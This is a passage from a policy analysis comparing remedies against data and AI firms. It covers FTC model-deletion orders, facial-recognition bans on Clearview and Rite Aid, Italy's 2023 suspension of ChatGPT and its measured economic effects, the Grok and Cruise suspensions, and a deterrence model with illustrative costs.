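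The groups that sued could not simply go back to court over those sales, because they had promised not to sue. They can ask the judge to relax that promise only if the five-year ban has expired and a change in the law prohibits or limits Clearview's sales to Illinois agencies. A law like HB 5521 might qualify.

Other Illinois residents did not make that promise, but anyone who sued over police sales would have to deal with the contractor exemption. The courts are still defining its limits. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services, Inc* (2026) summarises an April 2026 appeal about whether the exemption covers only firms that work exclusively for government, and what "when working for" an agency means. The firm in that case provided disability services and used its employees' fingerprints to record their hours. It got between 60 and 73 per cent of its revenue from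 a state department, according to Perkins Coie's *BIPA's Government Contractor Exemption*. The meaning of "when working for" matters for Clearview because it scans faces before any particular agency has asked it to search for them.

A California jury trial, *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, is due to begin on 1 March 2027, ten weeks before the Illinois bans end, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. The plaintiffs allege that Clearview's database violates California's constitution and its privacy and consumer protection laws. A verdict for them would not extend the Illinois bans, but it could lead to new limits on Clearview in a much larger state.

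## How does deleting a model compare with banning its use?

The FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and made it destroy the images it had collected and anything built from them. According to Perez, the law has these two tools against a capability that already exists: an authority can make a firm destroy the model or forbid the firm to use it.

A deletion order covers whatever the firm built with the data at issue, whether or not the product harms anyone. A ban applies because of what a system does, so it covers even lawfully built models.

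### The FTC's deletion orders

Deleting only the data is a weak remedy because training has already adjusted the numbers inside the model, so the firm can erase the data and go on selling the product. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement in AI training, argues that a law that covers only the source files "effectively subsidizes the shortcut". If the likely penalty is smaller than the price of a licence, it is rational for a firm to take the data without permission.

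For years the FTC made offenders delete the data they had collected, and sometimes pay a fine, but let them keep the algorithms (Goland, 2024, *Algorithmic Disgorgement*). In September 2019 it fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented. He pointed out that the fine did not take away the value the data had added to YouTube's predictive algorithm, according to *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law review article that traces how the FTC changed course.

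The change came two months later, with the order against Cambridge Analytica. The table shows the deletion orders that Wilf-Townsend lists. The law firm Locke Lord (2024) summarises the allegations against Edmodo and Ring.

| Firm and date of order | What the FTC alleged | What the firm had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, November 2019 | It told Facebook users that it would not collect identifying information, collected it anyway and used it to train advertising algorithms | The data, and any algorithms or equations that came from it |
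| Everalbum, May 2021 | It misled users of its photo app about face recognition, and kept photographs after people deactivated their accounts | Those photographs, face data made without consent, and models built with users' biometric information |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, March 2022 | They collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data and models built with it |
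| Edmodo, June 2023 | Its education platform collected children's data without the required parental consent | The data and models built with it |
| Ring, June 2023 | It let employees and contractors see customers' videos, and failed to keep hackers out of their cameras | Recordings, and models developed by reviewing and annotating them |
| Rite Aid, February 2024 | It used facial recognition unfairly | Customers' images and any models derived from them |
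| X-Mode Social, April 2024 | It sold location data that could reveal visits to sensitive places | Specified data and models built with it |
| Avast, June 2024 | It sold people's browsing data after claiming that its software would block online tracking | Specified data, and models or software based on it |
| Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, January 2025 | They sold sensitive location data without proper consent | Specified data and models built with it |

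The Everalbum order gave the company 90 days to destroy any "affected work product", a phrase the order introduced and several later orders reused. It defined the phrase as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" app users' biometric information. Because of the words "in part", the definition covers a model even if nearly all of its training data was lawful.

The order against Ring contained an exception for cases where deletion was "technically infeasible". Deleting a file is easy, so the exception presumably covers models that Ring could not separate from the rest of its software.

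The FTC did not order deletion every time it could have. In 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant and using them to train voice recognition. Wilf-Townsend notes that Amazon kept the models it had already trained. The order only barred it from building or improving future models with recordings it was supposed to delete. This is closer to a ban than to model deletion, although it limits the use of data, not the use of a model. An FTC official, Ben Wiseman, said the choice of remedy depended on the facts of each case, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool* (2023).

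These orders provide little evidence of how much deletion harms a firm. Cambridge Analytica had announced its closure in 2018, more than a year before the order. The FTC's complaints contain few details about the models, so outsiders cannot tell how valuable the models were. Wilf-Townsend thinks Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum probably had fairly specialised tools that depended heavily on the unlawful data. None of the listed orders required a firm to destroy a large general-purpose language model.

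All but the first of these orders became final under the Biden administration, and Wilf-Townsend's list ends a week before that administration left office. The agency has since set aside its order against Rytr, and it may now be more reluctant to make a firm destroy a model.

The remedy's legal basis is also uncertain, because no court had ruled on it when Wilf-Townsend wrote. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, noted in 2022 that the FTC can often get terms in a settlement that a court might not grant. Wilf-Townsend nevertheless believes the FTC can still seek deletion after the 2021 Supreme Court decision that limited its power to obtain money, because a deletion order is forward-looking and involves no payment. Margot Kaminski, the reviewer for Jotwell, suspects the commissioners were developing a replacement for the power they had lost.

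### Tainted data and harmful use

The legal scholar Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies. The article is forthcoming in the UC Irvine Law Review, and Jotwell reviewed it in September 2025.

Lee calls a remedy data-based when it applies to a firm that broke the law while making the model, usually by taking data it had no right to. Destroying the model takes away what the firm gained, even if the model itself is harmless. In Everalbum, a clear example, the app may have been good at grouping holiday photographs by face, but the company had no right to train it on those faces.

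The other remedy is use-based and applies when a model hurts people in operation, even if the firm obtained all the training data lawfully. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women would be an example. The purpose of withdrawing such a tool is to protect consumers, and Lee compares this to a product recall. She describes this remedy and the first as "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics".

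The Rite Aid clause fits neither description well. The alleged wrong was unfair use, not unlawful collection. Frazier and Lee (2026) also discuss this point in the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Yet the clause determines what Rite Aid must destroy based on where the data came from, so it generally spared the vendors' software that had produced the false alerts. If Rite Aid had used its images to train a harmless program for counting shoppers, it would have had to destroy that program.

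The clause also reaches further than earlier orders. It required Rite Aid to tell outside recipients of its images to delete any models they had trained on them, even if those recipients had never accused anyone of shoplifting. According to Jotwell, Lee regards this as a marked shift.

The part of the clause that covers photographs is easier to defend, because the watchlist was a working part of the system and somebody could load it into new software as long as it existed. But the five-year ban was better suited to addressing the face matching, because it applied to any facial recognition system Rite Aid might use in its shops, whoever had made it.

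Lee's comparison with recalls suggests that a time-limited ban could be one of the stronger responses to a harmful AI product, short of destroying it. Recalls range from a warning label or a small repair to a halt in production with refunds. They require only "a pattern of hazardous defect", not proof that the maker behaved badly. Lee accepts that destruction may be right for an egregious offence or a very large potential harm, but thinks many cases will not meet that standard.

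### How much bad data should condemn a model?

*America’s Next “Stop Model!”* (Hutson and Winters) argues for much wider use of deletion. It says businesses whose algorithms cause harm should lose significant portions of the datasets, algorithms and models affected by illegally acquired data. Wilf-Townsend quotes Hutson and Winters's view that this would discourage "wanton data extractionism" and hold firms accountable for what is in their datasets.

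Part of their argument is that an agency investigating a firm usually doesn't know which data went into which model, though the firm knows or could know. If the firm must delete any model built with unlawful data, it has good reason to keep careful records showing which models didn't use that data. Winters told CyberScoop that a company without such records might have to delete more than it otherwise would.

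Supporters also think deletion hurts companies in a way that fines do not. Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser, told CyberScoop that a large technology company can spend $5 million on staff T-shirts, whereas "the data and the models are where the money is". Gesser and colleagues make a similar point about models that took years and millions of dollars to develop. Both arguments depend on the model being hard to replace, which is true of only some models.

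Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion can deter misconduct and prevent continuing harm. A model may still reveal personal details from its training data after the firm has erased the originals. Google researchers, for example, extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT. He objects to the words "in whole or in part", which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Under that rule, it doesn't matter how much of the data was unlawful, how much that data contributed to the model's value, or what the firm intended.

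He illustrates the problem with Shakespeare's complete works, which come to about 1.18 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009 per cent of the total. If training on Shakespeare had been unlawful, the rule would require deleting the model, even though its ability to write software or translate documents depended very little on his works. The same would be true if a single 500-word blog post had been used unlawfully.

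Traditional disgorgement takes only the profit that came from the wrong, and a court has to estimate how much that is. Model deletion skips the estimate and removes the whole model, however much of its value came from the wrong. For this reason, Wilf-Townsend thinks "algorithmic disgorgement" is a misleading name.

The threat of deletion could also distort private lawsuits. A newspaper or novelist with a modest claim could demand a very large settlement if the developer would have to delete its main product after losing at trial. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles, and by early 2024 four of the 16 copyright complaints against makers of generative AI had explicitly asked for models to be destroyed.

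Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably fair. If not, a court should consider whether the firm knowingly broke the law, what harm the model would continue to cause, and whether a narrower remedy would work. He compares an innocent developer to someone who unknowingly builds across a neighbour's boundary. Where the overlap is small and demolition would be expensive, courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay for the land.

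Jotwell's reviewer doubts that the test would be easy to apply. One attraction of deletion is that nobody has to put a price on a loss of privacy, and a test based on the model's value brings back the problem of pricing. The criticism is fair for middle cases, such as a general model that a firm has fine-tuned on a small, valuable and unlawful dataset. It matters less in extreme cases, where a judge doesn't need a precise figure to see that a face recognition model trained on stolen images of faces gets its value from them.

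The proportionality objection is weaker against a ban than against deletion, because an authority can adjust a ban's length and scope. It can choose six months instead of five years, or ban one use and allow others, but it can't partly delete a single model. The authority can still choose the wrong penalty, though, and a ban's length isn't automatically tied to what the firm gained.

### What the firm can rebuild

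Deletion removes a model the firm already has, whereas a ban stops the firm from using one for a set period. After a deletion order, the firm can normally train a new model on data it has a right to use. The orders on the list define the forbidden models by their source data, so a replacement trained on permitted data would be lawful even if it had exactly the same abilities, unless the order also contains a ban.

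How hard it is to replace a deleted model depends on what the firm has kept. A firm that saved a version from before the unlawful data went in may be able to start again from there, but many firms have no such version. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told CyberScoop that AI systems are "not designed to be rolled back to certain points in time". Deletion can also remove a tool for building the replacement, because firms use existing models to help train new ones.

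The wording of the order also affects whether it covers models trained on a deleted model's output. Suppose a firm uses its old model to generate artificial faces, deletes the model, and trains a new one on those faces. The Cambridge Analytica order covered anything that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the unlawful data, which would plausibly include the new model. The definition in the Everalbum order refers to models developed "using" users' biometric information, and Everalbum's lawyers could at least have argued that artificial faces were not users' biometric information.

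Sometimes a firm cannot rebuild because it has no lawful source for the data. Cambridge Analytica had used information from tens of millions of Facebook users and could hardly have asked each of them for permission. For such a firm, deletion amounts to a permanent ban on that product, even though the order allows it to rebuild.

Under a ban, the firm keeps its model and may be able to improve it. A software maker under an order like Rite Aid's could spend the years of the ban testing and retraining, then return with a better product. That is a good result if the aim is repair, but a poor one if the firm built the model on stolen data, because the firm still gets the benefit, only later. Waiting also hurts the firm, however. Customers move to rivals, staff leave, and a model that was excellent when the ban began may be out of date when it ends.

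A ban also preserves something of value to other people, whereas deletion destroys it. Wilf-Townsend notes that the two sides in a private lawsuit can avoid that waste, because the developer can pay the winner not to enforce the deletion order. This would be more awkward for a public agency, since it would be selling permission to keep profiting from a breach of the law. A more radical proposal, published in Lawfare, was to release the wrongfully obtained data to the public so that society gets some benefit from it. That would be a terrible idea in most of the FTC's cases. For example, publishing the children's records from Kurbo's weight-loss app would harm those children again.

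### Who else loses when products share a model

The damage from deletion can spread well beyond one product. Gesser and colleagues explain that firms often train several models on the same dataset, and that one model's output may be another's input. One batch of unlawful data could therefore force a firm to delete a whole chain of models.

Other companies may also depend on the model. For example, a developer might train a general model partly on children's conversations that it collected unlawfully through a companion app, then license the model to a hospital for writing up notes and to a bank for detecting fraud. If the developer has to delete the model, the hospital and the bank lose their tools even though neither did anything wrong. A ban on offering the companion app to children would let them keep their tools, but the developer would also keep a model that it had improved with the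 children's conversations.

Lee raises the same problem in her article, according to Jotwell. Several firms may help make and adapt one AI system, so deletion can do heavy damage to customers of the underlying model while the firm responsible for the harm loses little. This objection is strongest when one customer misused the model. It is weaker when the developer took the data, because the developer is then the right target, although its customers still need protection. An authority could give them time to switch, or let the developer keep running the old model until it has trained a replacement without that data.

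Bans can also hurt bystanders. If an authority forbade the developer to supply any system that summarises conversations, the hospital would still lose its note-taking tool. A ban is more likely to spare other users if it defines the capability narrowly and can single out the harmful use.

### An illustrative comparison of costs

Deletion sounds like the harsher penalty, but it can be the cheaper one. The figures here are invented to show why.

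Suppose a feature earns a firm $2 million a month after running costs, and an authority orders the firm to delete the model behind it. Retraining on clean data takes three months and costs $1 million, and the feature is offline until the new model is ready. The firm also loses $6 million in earnings, so deletion costs it $7 million in total, the same as a ban of three and a half months. A one-year ban on the feature would cost it $24 million.

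If retraining still takes three months but becomes more expensive, the order eventually reverses:

| Cost of retraining | Total cost of deletion | Cost of a one-year ban | Heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $7 million | $24 million | Ban |
| $10 million | $16 million | $24 million | Ban |
| $18 million | $24 million | $24 million | Neither |
| $50 million | $56 million | $24 million | Deletion |

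Deletion is the heavier penalty if retraining costs more than $18 million, the amount the firm would earn in the nine months that the ban continues after retraining ends. A five-year ban like Rite Aid's would cost this firm $120 million, and retraining would then have to cost more than $114 million for deletion to be the heavier penalty.

The time retraining takes can also reverse the result. If retraining cost only $1 million but took a year, because the firm had to collect new data with people's consent, deletion would cost $25 million. If clean data did not exist, the firm would lose $2 million a month for as long as the feature would otherwise have earned it.

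These sums assume that customers come back when the feature does, and that it would earn enough in later years to make retraining worthwhile. They also assume that the feature shuts down on the day of the order. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models, about as long as the imaginary firm needs for retraining. If the firm could run the old model until the deadline, it might lose no revenue, and deletion would cost it only $1 million. The WW order may have ruled this out, because it forbade the company to benefit from the children's data it had already collected, according to Gesser and colleagues.

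Together, the two remedies cost the firm less than the sum of their separate costs, because it can retrain while the one-year ban runs. The combined cost is $25 million, only $1 million more than the ban alone. In a combined order like Rite Aid's, deletion may therefore add little to the financial penalty and matter mainly because it removes the data and the model.

Deletion can cost more than a ban when several features share the model. Suppose four features, each earning $2 million a month, all depend on the deleted model. Three months offline costs $24 million, and retraining brings the total to $25 million. A one-year ban on the single feature that caused the harm still costs $24 million. With ten such features, deletion costs $61 million, and most of the loss comes from features that nobody had complained about.

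To judge whether deletion or a ban is the harsher penalty, an authority would need to know how much retraining costs, how long it takes and how many products share the model. The firm has most of that information, and in settlement talks it has a reason to exaggerate the cost of whichever remedy it wants to avoid.

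## What happens when an AI service is suspended until it is fixed?

The best-documented case is Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, which lasted four weeks in the spring of 2023. Because it began suddenly and applied to only one country, economists could use it to estimate what people lose when an AI service disappears.

### Why Italy stopped ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that strangers might also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an investigation after press reports about the bug. On 30 March its president signed an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

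The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list its four grounds:

- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using that data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which made the data inaccurate.
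- The terms of service set a minimum age of 13, but nothing checked users' ages.

The leak had prompted the investigation, but it was not one of the grounds.

The order took effect when OpenAI received it. ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The Decoder (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. The block stopped OpenAI from collecting new data from Italian users, but it did little for Italians whose data had already been used to train the model, because the model kept running everywhere else.

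### The conditions for coming back

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the authority's board by video two days later. The Garante set its terms on 11 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures and commits the authority to lifting the suspension once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, which were due by 30 April. The accompanying press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), says that the urgency that justified the order would then be gone. The table groups the nine measures by subject.

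| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data for training, and show users this notice before they register or return | 30 April | Published a new policy, with links on the home, login and registration pages |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead, one of two options the Garante had offered |
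| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data | 30 April | Put forms online |
| Correct false information about people, or delete their data if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by form or email, and said it was still researching correction |
| Turn away users who give an age under 18 | 30 April | Asked for a date of birth, turned away under-13s, and let older children in if they said a parent had agreed |
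| Submit a plan for real age checks, and start them by 30 September | 31 May | Sent a list of options in May, and chose an outside firm, Yoti, in September |
| Run an information campaign in all the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without agreeing them first |

On 28 April OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT was available again in Italy the same day (Fortune, 2023). The Garante's terms did not require an inspection before the service resumed. Some of the changes also helped people outside Italy. The form for keeping one's chats out of training data, for example, was open to all European users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

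OpenAI could meet these conditions in 17 days because they mostly concerned notices, forms and sign-up screens. The Garante had objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models, but it did not order the company to retrain or delete any of them, whereas the FTC might have. The age gate was weak because a child of 11 could enter a false year of birth. It was also looser than the Garante's wording, which called for excluding everyone under 18. People gained a clearer explanation and a way to opt out, but the model could still produce false statements about them.

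### What happened once the service was running again

The two remaining conditions caused more trouble. For the information campaign, OpenAI placed notices in the newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa* and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. It also published a web page for users and proposed a joint video with the Garante. On 18 May the Garante objected strongly because it had not agreed to any of this beforehand. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages. In June the Garante replied that the newspaper and television plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach enough people, and it refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

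Progress on the age checks was also slow. In May OpenAI sent the Garante five possible methods and pointed out that European regulators had no common position on age checks. It announced that it had chosen Yoti on 29 September, one day before the checks were due to begin. One of Yoti's methods estimates a user's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years, so it could easily mistake a 12-year-old for a 13-year-old.

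OpenAI met the first seven conditions two days early, while Italian users were still locked out. The disputes concerned the two conditions that fell due after users regained access. Those two were also harder to meet, so the timing may not fully explain the disputes, but OpenAI clearly had less to lose by then. The Garante had reserved the right to take further urgent measures if OpenAI's changes were inadequate, but it chose to pursue a fine instead.

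### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante had continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and in January 2024 it formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR. On 2 November 2024, 19 months after the suspension order, it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the March 2023 leak;
- started training without first identifying a legal basis;
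- given people inadequate privacy information;
- lacked age checks; and
- not carried out the earlier information campaign as ordered.

OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, a judge at the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it.

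Under the GDPR, a company with its main European base in one member state generally answers to that country's regulator for anything that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act against it. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as the company's European base on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante made its formal accusations. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body where the EU's privacy regulators coordinate. According to that opinion, an open case moves to the new lead regulator.

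In the ruling, the judge did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections and so did not decide whether the company had broken the law. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), an article from the Cross-Border Data Forum, a group that studies rules on international data flows, therefore goes too far when it says that the ruling overturned the substance of the Garante's decision. The Garante has since taken the decision off its website and describes the removal as temporary.

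The suspension order was not part of this appeal. OpenAI obeyed that order at once, and the Garante got most of what it wanted within a month. It has so far got nothing from the penalty, which took a year and a half to prepare. The court also noted that the GDPR lets national authorities take urgent provisional measures when another country's regulator leads the case. European powers over frontier models no longer come only from privacy law.

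### What Italian developers lost

Three papers have used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to measure the effects of the ban. GitHub publicly records what each user does in open projects and when. All three compare the change in Italian developers' activity with the change over the same period in nearby countries that still had ChatGPT. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works if developers in Italy and the other countries would have followed the same trend without the ban.

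Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days of the ban. Their paper covered about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France, and appeared while the ban was still in force.

The 50 per cent refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program published for others to install. Only about 2.4 per cent of developers who listed an employer or other organisation made a release on an average day, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity and code contributions did not change significantly. Developers who listed no organisation showed no significant effect on any measure. The effect on releases had faded by the third working day, so many developers may have just put off publishing for a day or two.

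In June 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied over 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before the ban and four after it. Their main measure was now whether a developer did any productive work on GitHub, such as submitting code, on a given day. They also divided developers by experience, based on the year each opened a GitHub account.

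This time they found no significant effect on output overall. Experienced developers' output did not change systematically either, though they closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for improvements). Less experienced developers did more work without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to do something productive on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed.

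The new result differs so much mainly because the economists measured much more common events instead of a rare one and grouped the developers differently. The broader measures in the first paper had not fallen significantly either. That paper had found the drop in releases mainly among people with older accounts, which fits the later finding that newcomers did not suffer.

The finding about newcomers is less certain than it sounds, because the study tested many outcomes and some were likely to look significant by chance. After Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for this, the increase in accepted changes remained strong, but only one of their three measures of output was still significant, and only by a lenient standard. They suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners faulty code that they could not recognise as faulty, though they accept that it may just have distracted them. The result also concerns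 the ChatGPT of early 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Today's models are far better at programming, so this finding is not a good reason to expect beginners to benefit from a suspension now.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a much longer period, following 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. They measured productivity by counting the projects each developer started, the changes they made to code and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. When Italians lost ChatGPT, this total fell by 6.4 per cent and their uptake of new programming languages fell by 8.4 per cent. Beginners lost the most productivity, which is the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

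Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short a period to judge software development, because developers work in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. That is a good reason to prefer their estimate when a suspension lasts several weeks. The loss was still modest. Italian developers averaged about six of the counted actions a week, so a 6.4 per cent fall means each lost about one and a half actions over the whole ban.

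A third figure in their paper is harder to interpret. The paper reports that developers shared 9.6 per cent more knowledge, for example by reviewing each other's code, after ChatGPT came back. Judging by the paper's model, the comparison seems to be with the weeks before the ban. If so, Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, and access alone cannot explain the rise.

### What happened to Italian share prices

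*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) summarises a working paper by Jeremy Bertomeu of Washington University in St. Louis and three researchers at the National University of Singapore. They compared Italian companies in industries that had adopted generative AI early, such as professional and technical services, with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the month of the ban, the Italian companies' shares returned 8.7 per cent less. Small and recently founded Italian firms did about 7 per cent worse than larger, older ones.

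The ban seems to have affected trading too. The gap between the prices at which people offered to buy and sell shares widened, especially for companies that few analysts or large investors followed. The researchers think this happened because small investors could no longer use ChatGPT to make sense of company information, while foreign investors still could.

An 8.7 per cent loss is surprisingly large, given that the service was four months old when the ban began. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect over many years, and a month without a chatbot could hardly wipe out a twelfth of them. Investors may have feared that the ban would last, or that Italy would restrict other AI tools. The study covers only one country and one month, so anything else that hurt these Italian industries in April 2023 could also have influenced the result. The study is better evidence that investors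 disliked the ban than of how much it cost.

Bertomeu criticizes the Garante for acting without consulting anybody and says that regulation should follow a careful analysis of costs and benefits. That is a reasonable requirement for permanent rules, but it is harder to meet in an emergency. The studies he and others have done also measure only costs, and don't put a value on what Italians gained from the privacy notices, the opt-out forms or the age gate.

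### How users got round the block

OpenAI blocked users based on their apparent location. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a computer in Milan seem to be in Zurich, and guides to reaching ChatGPT this way soon appeared online.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used the other EU countries to estimate how much people in Italy would have searched for such tools without the ban. On the first working day after the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 percentage points above that estimate, and they averaged about 21 points above it over the week. Google reports searches on a relative scale, so these figures don't show what share of Italians searched for a VPN. About 9 per cent more people used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, while ordinary use of Tor barely changed.

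These figures show that many people looked for a way round the block. Daily data on VPN use were not available, so it is unclear how many got back into ChatGPT. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, so VPNs were probably more useful at home. Bonabi and colleagues concluded that VPNs and switching to other AI tools were unlikely to have affected their results much.

If some Italians kept using ChatGPT, the studies underestimate the harm of losing it completely. The workaround also weakened the protection that justified the order, because people who used it were still giving ChatGPT their personal data under privacy terms that the Garante had found unlawful.

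### Grok and Cruise

Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. People were using it to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. X, the social network on which Grok runs, then restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people. Malaysia's communications regulator restored access on 23 January, saying that the company had introduced the safeguards it wanted. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February, after X promised improvements in writing, but warned that it could block Grok again.

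Both governments blocked the entire chatbot because of what one function could do, so people who used Grok to translate a letter or check a fact also lost access for two or three weeks. But the block stopped the harm from spreading through Grok in those countries, at least for users who didn't get round it, while the company worked on the function responsible.

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, never resumed its taxi service in California after the state suspended it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It said the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented information about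 their safety.

The department set no end date and told Cruise what it would have to do to apply for its permits again. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver on board. Two days after the suspension, it stopped driverless operations across the United States. It also replaced its chief executive and laid off about 900 employees. Cruise had not resumed driverless taxi rides in California when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

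### A condition instead of a date

Rite Aid and Clearview AI could not shorten their five-year bans by improving, whereas OpenAI could end its suspension in Italy by making changes. Any delay prolonged the time it went without its Italian users. The main advantage of an end condition is that it gives the firm a reason to fix the problem immediately. It also avoids prolonging a suspension that no longer serves a purpose. If the Garante had banned ChatGPT for a year, Italians would have waited eleven more months for a service that already had the new notices and forms.

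However, the firm has a reason to fix only what the conditions mention. The Garante gave OpenAI a list specific enough to work through, but the list did not require changes to the model. California wanted confidence that Cruise's cars were safe and that the company would be honest about them, which is much harder to specify. Such a condition comes closer to what the public needs, but the firm cannot know when it will have done enough. With a fixed date, employees, customers and investors at least know how long they must wait.

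The order of the conditions also matters, because an authority has the best chance of getting something difficult, such as working age checks, before the service returns. But making users wait until September for ChatGPT to get better age checks would have placed a heavy burden on them. The Garante could have reopened the service in stages, admitting adults first and teenagers once the checks worked, although it would still have needed some way to tell the two groups apart.

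### Who bears the cost

A suspension affects users as soon as it affects the firm. Italian developers lost some of their output even though they had not leaked anybody's data, and the share price study suggests that small and new companies suffered more than established ones. People who knew how to use a VPN, and whose employers allowed it, could avoid much of the loss. OpenAI lost access to one national market for four weeks. None of these studies estimated how much money it lost as a result, so they don't show whether the company or its users lost more.

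A fine would spare users this disruption but leave the service running, so a narrower suspension is often the better compromise. California let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers. Blocking only Grok's image editing would have left its other uses available, if the company could have enforced the block reliably.

The harm from a suspension has probably shifted from users towards the supplier since 2023. ChatGPT was then far ahead of most alternatives, so Italians who lost access had few substitutes. Several companies now offer models of similar quality, so most users could replace a suspended service within minutes unless they had built their own software around it. A suspension of the same length could cost the supplier more than it cost OpenAI, because some customers who switched would not come back.

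## Do bans deter misbehaviour?

A penalty deters a firm if the firm expects to lose more from the penalty than it would gain by misbehaving. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its standard form in 1968. In the simplest version of his model, an offender compares the gain from an offence with the loss from the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose a firm could save $5 million by skipping safety tests, but believes this would carry a one-in-ten chance of a $100 million penalty. The expected loss is $10 million, so the firm does better to run the tests.

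### What a ban costs the firm

A fine costs the firm the sum on the order. A ban costs it the profit it would have earned from the capability while the ban lasts, plus the profit from customers who leave and never return. Firms value future profit less than money today, so they discount it. If a capability earns a steady profit of A dollars a year, the ban lasts T years and the annual discount rate is r, the profit lost during the ban is worth:

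A × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula assumes that profit arrives evenly through the year and that discounting is continuous.

A firm that earns $20 million a year from a capability would lose $100 million under a five-year ban. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that loss is worth about $79 million on the day the ban begins. If the chance of a ban is one in ten, the expected cost is $7.9 million. The threat would therefore deter this firm only from misconduct that gains it less than $7.9 million.

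A ban costs the firm more if some customers never come back. If those customers provided a quarter of its profit, then from the sixth year on the firm would earn $5 million a year less than it would have without the ban. This would add about $30 million to the cost of the ban and raise the expected cost to $10.9 million.

The table leaves out lost customers and varies the length of the ban and the chance of receiving one.

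| Length of ban | Cost to a banned firm | Expected cost at a one-in-ten chance | Expected cost at a three-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $19 million | $1.9 million | $5.7 million |
| 5 years | $79 million | $7.9 million | $23.6 million |
| 10 years | $126 million | $12.6 million | $37.9 million |
| Permanent | $200 million | $20 million | $60 million |

Doubling a ban from five years to ten raises the expected burden on a would-be offender by only about 60 per cent, because people give less weight to later years, while doubling the chance of a ban doubles that burden. An agency may therefore deter more misbehaviour by catching more offenders than by imposing longer bans.

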